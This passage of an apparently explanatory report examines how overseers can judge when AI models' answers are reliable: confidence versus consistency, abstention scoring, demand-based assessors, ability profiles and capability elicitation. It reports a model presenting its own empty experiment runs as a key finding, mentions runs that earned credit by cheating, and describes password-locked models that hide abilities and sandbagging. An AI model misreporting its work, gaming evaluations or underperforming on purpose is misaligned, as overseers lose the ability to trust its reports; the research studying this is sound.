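consistency = 1 − *H*/ln *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all the probability on one option. It doesn't depend on which option is right.

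Suppose the clinic's model answers three questions with four options each. It has learned the correct answer to the first. On the second, it has learned a maximum dose from thousands of web pages written before the regulator lowered the limit, so it nearly always gives the old figure. It guesses on the third.

| Question | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the other options | Accuracy | Consistency |
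|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Outdated dose | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Guess | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence score that rises with consistency is the same for the outdated dose and the known fact. It is lowest for the guess, although the guess is 25 times more likely to be right than the outdated dose.

The trained models behaved similarly on the medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

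Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by a single digit, and the training data included addition of single digits and multiplication by larger numbers. When the arithmetic-trained models answered questions about medicine or academic subjects, their confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy.

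The course of training supports the same conclusion. The models' confidence began to track consistency early on. In medicine and the academic subjects, it began to track accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. Yax and colleagues compare this later stage to an outside observer who learns from examples where a model does well. That knowledge is accurate but limited to questions like those examples. Consistency can be measured on any question, so a predictor based on it works on new subjects, though less precisely.

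The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model computes its answer probabilities, so it may have been simply copying them. The researchers repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, but the confidence still followed consistency.

The likely explanation is that a model has no direct access to the truth. If its training text repeats a falsehood, the model may learn it as firmly as a fact, and both can produce the same internal signal. Sampling has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues' success in transferring self-assessment to programming is consistent with this explanation, since a model that followed its own consistency would also beat chance on a new subject.

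Consistency is still a useful guide in fields where the model is strong, because most of its consistent answers there are right. It is least useful in fields where the model has learned many falsehoods, and an overseer can identify those fields only by testing the model on questions from them with known answers. The study covered small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. A larger model might catch some of its consistent mistakes by working out the answer in a different way.

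### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess partly because training and tests reward them for always giving an answer. Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 1,000 questions where each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model will score about 100 points more by guessing than by abstaining, but it will also give about 900 wrong answers.

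Tests can remove this incentive by taking points away for wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test of factual recall, among the tests that account for abstention in their scoring. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the newest models, often abstained on that test when it would otherwise have been wrong.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* also recommends scoring the confidence that models state, because a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is abstaining on the right questions. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Stating the true 70% gives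 the lowest possible average, so the score rewards honesty. In one of the tests by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, and the two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

An overseer who tells a model the stakes may not be able to rely on it to decide when to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. By Chow's rule, a model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. As the penalty rose, the models' confidence stayed about the same, as it should have, but they still answered almost every question.

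The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the formula themselves, using the confidence the models had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved the results of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero because its stated confidence was too high, so declining every question would have been better. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

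Barkan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts. This raised its profits, though it didn't become better at telling which ones it could complete.

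The two results are more consistent than they first appear. A contract with equal gains and losses is worth accepting at a confidence of 50%. Wang and colleagues also found that models' decisions largely matched their stated confidence when the penalty was 5 or less, but not when it was 10 or more. Models seem to act on their confidence when the penalty for a mistake is modest, but not to require more confidence when the penalty is very large.

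Instructions can sometimes help. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) asked models to make code run faster, including code that they couldn't usefully improve. Without a penalty, they always edited such code. With a penalty set for 90% confidence, they left it alone 44% of the time, and they never declined to edit code that they could improve. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* found that a single instruction made agents act on their own judgement of whether a question was answerable. But Wang and colleagues found that telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. When the stakes are high, it is safer to take the confidence score from the model, recalibrate it on marked questions, and apply the threshold outside the model.

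## Predicting success from what a question demands

An overseer can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly by comparing what the question requires with what the model has managed in past tests. This method doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence, which still comes from the model after an overseer recalibrates it and can be as high for a well-learned mistake as for a fact. Because the test answers have been marked, the record includes mistakes the model made confidently.

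An average test score is too coarse to predict whether an AI system will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a given problem, even one that is plainly easy or plainly hard. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a high jumper who has cleared 85% of all attempts. A coach learns little from that figure without knowing the heights of the bars, but can predict failure at three metres from knowing that the athlete can clear two.

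### Training an assessor

An assessor, which predicts a system's success on a question before it answers, takes four steps to build.

1. Give the system a large set of questions with known answers, and mark each response right or wrong.
2. Describe each question by a list of numbers, known as its features.
3. Train a classifier to predict the marks from the features.
4. Compute the same features for each new question. The classifier then gives a probability of success, to which the overseer can apply a threshold.

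*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) describes two advantages of predicting success without seeing the system's answer. The overseer doesn't have to run the system on questions it will predictably get wrong, and a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead the assessor.

The choice of features matters most. Many assessors use embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text. An assessor that uses them might learn that the system does badly on questions like those in a certain chemistry test, which is little help with a different test. Zhou and colleagues wanted features that mean the same thing on any question, so they rated what each question demands of whoever tries to answer it.

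### Rating the demands of 16,108 questions

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, that each rate one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 (very high or beyond). Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of everyday life, the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, formal subjects such as mathematics, and applied fields such as medicine and law.

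The remaining two rubrics cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete, both of which make it harder without requiring more skill. Ten easy sums marked all-or-nothing require no more arithmetic skill than one, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number is the probability that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

The levels are based on people, so they don't change when AI systems improve. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, so about one in a hundred can answer a level 3 question and one in ten thousand can answer a level 5 question.

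GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. One question about a 58-year-old man got 5 for applied knowledge, 4 for natural science, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score on it doesn't necessarily mean weak logical reasoning.

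### From success rates to an ability profile

The next step is to measure how a system's success rate falls as each demand rises. A question that needs simple arithmetic and advanced law could make a system look bad at arithmetic when its real weakness is law. At each level of a demand, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

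*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*a*(*d* − *θ*))),

where *d* is the demand, *θ* is the system's ability and *a* sets how steeply success falls. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is 50%. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives an ability profile.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. This means it fails half the time on questions at that level of demand, so an overseer shouldn't assume it is reliable up to that level. If *a* were 1.5, its chance of success would reach 95% only at a demand of 2.3, about two levels lower.

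Unlike an average score, an ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions behind this curve. If a tester included each of the 699 hardest ones 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and hence the ability, would stay the same. The estimate also uses only one system's results. Item response theory, the standard method in educational testing, usually infers ability and difficulty together from a group of test-takers, so its estimates can change when new systems join the group.

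### Comparing abilities with demands

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on the same four scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose the scales measure logical reasoning, medical knowledge, arithmetic and understanding other minds, and the question asks for a dose adjustment in a rare kidney disease.

| | Logical reasoning | Medical knowledge | Arithmetic | Understanding other minds |
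|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The prediction is failure, because the system's medical knowledge is two levels too low. With *a* at 1.5, the curve for knowledge alone gives about a 5% chance of success, and the system's surplus arithmetic ability can't make up for that. Comparing averages would have predicted success, since the average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25.

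Unlike a single confidence score, the comparison also suggests what might help. If the clinic supplied a reference text that cut the knowledge demand from 4 to 1 without raising any other demand much, the same curve would give about an 82% chance of success.

Real questions often make several demands at once, and the profile alone doesn't determine how they combine. Zhou and colleagues therefore get their best predictions from an assessor trained on each question's 19 numbers. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the knowledge demand is above 3.

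### Accuracy on new tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained such an assessor for each of 15 language models and compared it with two others. One used averaged word embeddings, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They tested all three on held-out questions from tasks in the training data, on unseen tasks, and on entire unseen benchmarks.

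The table gives the AUROC, followed by the average gap between predicted and actual success rates in percentage points. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84; 1.1 | 0.81; 2.2 | 0.75; 3.7 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81; 3.2 | 0.74; 4.7 | 0.48; 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84; 4.3 | 0.79; 7.5 | 0.69; 12.1 |

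On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though they were better calibrated. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings did slightly worse than chance on average. For GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.40, so they tended to rank its wrong answers above its right ones. Training the demand-based assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The 4 seconds exclude the time needed to rate the questions, which only needs doing once for all models.

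The averages hide how much worse the assessor does on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-405B, but only 0.68 to 0.73 for the six reasoning models. This weakness matters more now than when the paper came out, because today's leading models are reasoning models. Yona and colleagues' simulation showed that with an AUROC of about 0.7, keeping the error rate low means losing many right answers.

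Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on new benchmarks to gaps in the training questions, which included few very hard ones and left many combinations of demands untested. They suggest that better coverage could raise performance there to the level on familiar tasks. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it.

The questions were also cleaner than those an overseer would meet, since real users ask plenty of ambiguous ones. Zhou and colleagues dropped more than a quarter of the original 21,996 questions, mainly because GPT-4o rated them very ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, or because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on how to mark a response.

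### How many questions an overseer could accept

PredictaBoard, designed by Pacchiardi and colleagues, measures how much work a system could safely take on, which AUROC does not. It scores a system and an assessor as a pair, by the largest share of questions the assessor can accept while keeping the error rate on those questions within 5%, 10% or 20%. It scores them together because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and accuracy alone doesn't measure whether anyone can anticipate a system's failures. A system that is right half the time can score higher than one that is right two-thirds of the time if its assessor predicts well which questions it will get right.

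Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models, each with 12 simple assessors that used embeddings or other basic features of the text. They trained the assessors on the models' results from part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They then tested the assessors on the rest of MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that was not in the training data.

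Even on new questions from the familiar test, most assessors performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The top pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of questions at a 20% error limit, but this is a modest achievement because the most accurate model got 75% right without an assessor. The share dropped sharply at a 10% limit and was near zero for every pair at limits below 5%.

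The shares were lower again on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs did best. An overseer who chose a pair for its results on familiar questions might therefore choose a poor one for unfamiliar questions. The shares are also somewhat inflated, because PredictaBoard uses the same answers to pick each threshold and to report its error rate. Certifying a threshold with a margin for chance error, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, would usually mean accepting fewer questions.

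These assessors might have done better with demand ratings, which they didn't use. But Zhou and colleagues' embedding-based assessor reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, so better features can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of questions. Suppose a test combines 500 easy questions, of which a system gets 95% right, with 500 hard ones, of which it gets 35% right. An assessor that can only tell which half a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.83 on the whole test and 0.5 within either half.

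Zhou and colleagues pooled 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, whereas PredictaBoard's familiar questions all came from one benchmark. The clinic's questions are all about drugs, so the clinic should expect results closer to PredictaBoard's until it has tested an assessor on its own questions.

### Ability profiles and real work

Most workplaces have no large set of marked questions on which to test an AI system, so Prunty and colleagues asked employees about their work instead. They used demand-rated benchmarks to profile six AI systems on 18 capabilities. These differ from Zhou and colleagues' set and include memory, planning and dealing with objects. The researchers then asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their activities, and combined these ratings with the AI profiles to produce suitability scores.

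This approach makes good use of employees' knowledge of their own jobs, which change more slowly than models. Employees may be poor at predicting what an AI system can do, and any such prediction soon goes out of date. The six systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, so choosing the right tasks may matter more to an organisation than choosing the right supplier.

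The weakness is that an ability's importance to a task doesn't show how much of that ability the task demands. Suppose a task depends equally on knowledge and arithmetic. A system with level 2 knowledge and level 4 arithmetic would average 3, as would a system with level 3 in both, but if the task demands level 3 in each, the first would probably fail. Prunty and colleagues say their scores don't test whether a system meets a threshold, and recommend using them only to choose what to pilot.

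Rankings on general indexes are an even poorer guide to a particular job. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. An overseer who used the overall ranking to choose a model for programming would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

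Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. They met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for employees.

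Part of the gap arises because a system must meet every requirement of a task. If a task has ten requirements and a system has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. The kind of task also matters, as Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long outputs or several valid answers because they are hard to mark automatically. An ability profile built from the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence about the open-ended work that Epoch tested.

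The gap is narrowing in places. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has risen from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the rise doesn't come from the models alone.

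### Can a language model rate the questions?

Prunty and colleagues argue that having one language model judge the difficulty of questions that test others is not circular, because the rating model only applies a rubric that contains human expertise. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against the consensus of five people on 900 ratings, 50 for each demand. The average agreement was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

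That is reassuring about the rubrics in general, but less so about their use in the clinic. All five raters were among the paper's authors, and some questions were beyond their expertise. GPT-4o's agreement with them was lowest, at 0.75, on applied knowledge, which includes medicine and law. GPT-4o rated each question from its text alone, so a question that looks routine but depends on an obscure drug interaction could get too low a rating. The assessor would then overestimate the chance of success on the kind of question that most needs a pharmacist.

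A better argument for the ratings is that they predict success on benchmarks the assessor has never seen. They could be useful for such predictions even if people disagreed with some of the ratings.

### New releases and changes of wording

A question's demands stay the same when a developer releases a new model, but the ability profile has to be measured again. This needn't take much work. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a much smaller selection of their questions, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point to assessors that learn from many models at once, which reduces the testing each new model needs.

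A more serious problem is the shortage of hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in Zhou and colleagues' study, got 84% of the questions right and often succeeded at level 5. Current models would leave an assessor few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the questions now rated 5 into levels from 5 to 10, but someone also has to write enough questions at those levels and know the answers. A profile also describes only the setup tested, which may not bring out a model's full ability. For example, Zhou and colleagues ran o1 at its low reasoning setting.

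Small changes of wording are harder to handle. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that rephrasing a prompt can produce wildly different results, and that a model's success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones in the same field. If a system is right 90% of the time with one phrasing and 50% with another, and both phrasings make the same demands, an assessor that uses only the demands can do no better than predict 70% for each. Its predictions may be well calibrated on average, but they can't show the overseer which phrasing is worse. The fitted curves have a similar limitation. They always fall as demand rises, so they can't represent a system that fails at something easy and succeeds at something harder.

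A system can also fail at a task within its abilities because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best, but a very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. More ability normally helps, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. The paper therefore models the chance of success by multiplying two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the tendency is within a suitable range.

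The researchers measured four tendencies, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one doesn't know about. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone. However, the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, so the improvement in prediction may be smaller for a model in ordinary use.

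## Capability elicitation and what a test score shows

A test score shows how a system performed in one setup. A system that failed might have succeeded with a clearer prompt, a calculator or more computing time, so testers use elicitation to bring out its best performance. Without elicitation, a clinic that relies on the score may send its pharmacist questions that the model could have answered. But elicitation can also lead an overseer to overestimate how well the system will work for ordinary users, because the best result skilled testers can get may be far better than the answer an ordinary user gets.

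### Having an ability and showing it

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists many failures that reveal little about a model's ability (METR, 2024). The software around the model may cut off part of the instructions. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, wrongly state that it can't use the internet, or do part of the task and suggest that someone else finish it. METR calls such failures spurious if a small fix removes them and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. When a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, there is no obvious fix, and METR treats the failure as real. Tradeoffs fall between these two categories, because a fix for one task causes trouble on others. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of computing budget on long tasks. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it hasn't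 tested.

One philosophical definition makes the distinction more precise. A system has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, which doesn't imply that the system has intentions. A tester can check this by altering the question. The output should change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes.

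Suppose a nurse asks the clinic's model to calculate a dose at 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 20 kg, and it correctly answers 300 mg. If the weight changes to 24 kg, the answer should change to 360 mg, but changing the child's name should not affect it. A model that gives 300 mg for every weight is only repeating a common figure, and its first answer was right by coincidence. If its answers rise with the weight but are often wrong, it is attempting the calculation and getting it wrong, which is evidence that it lacks the ability. If it tells the nurse to consult a doctor instead, it hasn't attempted the calculation, so the refusal is not evidence either way. A model that refuses most questions therefore gives the tester little evidence of what it can do.

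The phrase "some conditions" needs a limit, or almost any system would qualify. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, allow any reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Even with this limit, it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because one successful prompt is enough to show the ability, but another prompt might still work after a hundred have failed.

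An overseer needs a stricter definition than this one, because a question can be outside a deployed system's competence even if the system would answer it reliably in another setup.

### What each stage of elicitation adds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved a model's performance by as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computation would have.

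Testers usually start with the prompt because it is easy to change. A better prompt can make the task clearer or get the model to work through it in steps. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) tested whether a checklist helped 14 models find breaches of a journal's guidelines. Nine found more with the checklist, two found fewer, and three found none either way. The largest gains came from models that had returned nothing without it. A low score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about ability, and no single prompt works best for every model.

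Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like. The clinic could put three of the pharmacist's past answers in the prompt, so that each answer from the model includes the dose, the daily maximum and any warnings. This helps most when the model has learned the information but presents it badly, and does little when the model hasn't learned it.

Tools can provide what a model may lack, such as exact calculation or current information. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy on questions a program could answer, but made comparisons with models without tools depend more on the wording of the prompt. Tools can also make answers worse. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated statistics on subjects such as health and personality, with and without web search. Searching raised the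 median error of a Claude Sonnet model by 140% and a Gemini Pro model by 77%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that setup, seemed to benefit, and its gain could have been due to chance.

More computing time lets a model plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of the longest tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

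Other tests found almost no benefit from a larger budget. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed the result. In the same tests, METR compared scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step, and found no clear advantage for the developers' specialised products over its own general-purpose ones. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a negligible gain from a larger budget for one model on a hard cybersecurity benchmark.

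AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual computing budget. The clinic's questions are more like HealthBench than hacking tasks, so letting the model work longer may not help much.

Repeated sampling gives the model several attempts at the same task, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Someone then has to pick out the successful attempt.

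Fine-tuning changes the model, so it can teach a new ability as well as reveal one the model already had. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) trained six small open models to choose and use tools. They improved substantially, and the Qwen models also got better with tools that weren't in the training data. Scores from before and after the training can't show how much of this ability the models already had.

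### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Greenblatt and colleagues hid a known ability in a model and tested which methods could recover it. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the strong performance without the password. Because they could measure how well the model did with the password, they knew how much of the ability each method recovered.

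Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. The weaker model was usually Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked ability in the others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. The main exception was explaining errors in code, where performance stayed well below the level with the password.

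Poor demonstrations were less effective. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below its full ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which used no demonstrations and only marked each answer right or wrong. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, so it rarely gave a right answer that the training could reward. A locked model that output random text never improved.

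These results suggest that fine-tuning is a powerful way to find hidden abilities, but the locks were artificial and may have been unusually easy to break. In a separate experiment, tiny models trained with a lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those given the lock later. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that an ability hidden for some other reason may be harder to bring out. The experiments don't show how well clever prompting works, because the researchers made no special effort to build locks that resist it.

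The best method needs good demonstrations, which the clinic's pharmacist could write. When no available expert can answer a question, testers may have neither good demonstrations nor reliable marks, so a low score is especially weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and testers could then infer little about its ability from a low score.

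### One success in ten tries

An elicited score can also be much too high for someone who wants advice. If a system has a chance *p* of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of being right at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A system that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries, since 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.03. Its chance of being right all ten times is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

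| Right on one try | Right at least once in ten | Right all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

Testers call the middle figure pass@10. They can estimate it without running many separate groups of ten. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula for a task that a system attempts *N* times with *C* successes:

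1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*).

This is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. For example, with 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for *k* = 5 is 45%.

The formulas apply to a single task, not to an average over many tasks. A model could average 30% because it always answers the same 30% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, and ten tries at each question would then still leave it at 30%. Real systems are somewhere between this case and one where the model has the same chance of success on every question. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

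METR runs each task only six times, so a system that "always failed" a task may still be able to do it. Six failures in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 39%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the same calculation for 128 failures in a row and gets an upper limit of about 2.3%. A system with that success rate would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. This matters a great deal if one success could cause a disaster, but very little to a nurse who asks only once.

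Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, but its average success rate was 52% and it succeeded all 20 times on only 11%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, and succeeded every time on 47.5% of the tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming, where scores fell by a factor of two to three when models had to succeed in all three tries rather than at least one.

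The result for Claude Opus 5 is partly good news for an overseer, because its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do dependably. Its average success rate on the others was about 36%. If it had succeeded 66.5% of the time on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. An overseer who could tell the tasks it does dependably from the others would know when to rely on it. Repeating a task is one way to find out, although 20 successes in 20 attempts show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above about 86%.

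### Who can use the best of ten answers

The figure for at least one success is useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests, but a nurse given ten different suggested doses can't pick the right one without already knowing it. In the office tasks, failures were hard to spot even from the system's own records, because many failed attempts ended normally after making valid changes.

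A majority vote can sometimes replace recognizing the correct answer. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, the most common answer in a large sample will probably be right. But if half of its answers give the same outdated dose, that dose will win the vote.

Test scores can also reflect help that users won't have. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly under two conditions. In one, the testers told the model whether each answer was right and stopped at the first success. In the other, they only confirmed that they had saved the answer, so the model had to judge for itself when it was done. Being able to resubmit improved scores on every benchmark. Feedback on correctness made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and on repairs to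 real software. An overseer who can't judge answers can't give this feedback, so the scores without it are the better guide.

### Scores for judging risk and scores for taking advice

A risk assessor wants to know the most that anyone could get a system to do, so an elicited ceiling is the right figure. Underestimating the system is more dangerous here than overestimating it. METR's guidelines give several reasons for using a ceiling. Someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, and if it is widely available, many users will try different ways to improve its performance. A criminal who needs only one working attack can also fail many times first.

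Current practice at METR and AISI reflects this purpose. METR first chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then runs the system on a larger, separate set. Reviewers look for runs that earned credit by cheating and check whether the system had enough tokens. AISI tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the results change with the budget. It also reports how consistently models succeed, as well as the best they can do.

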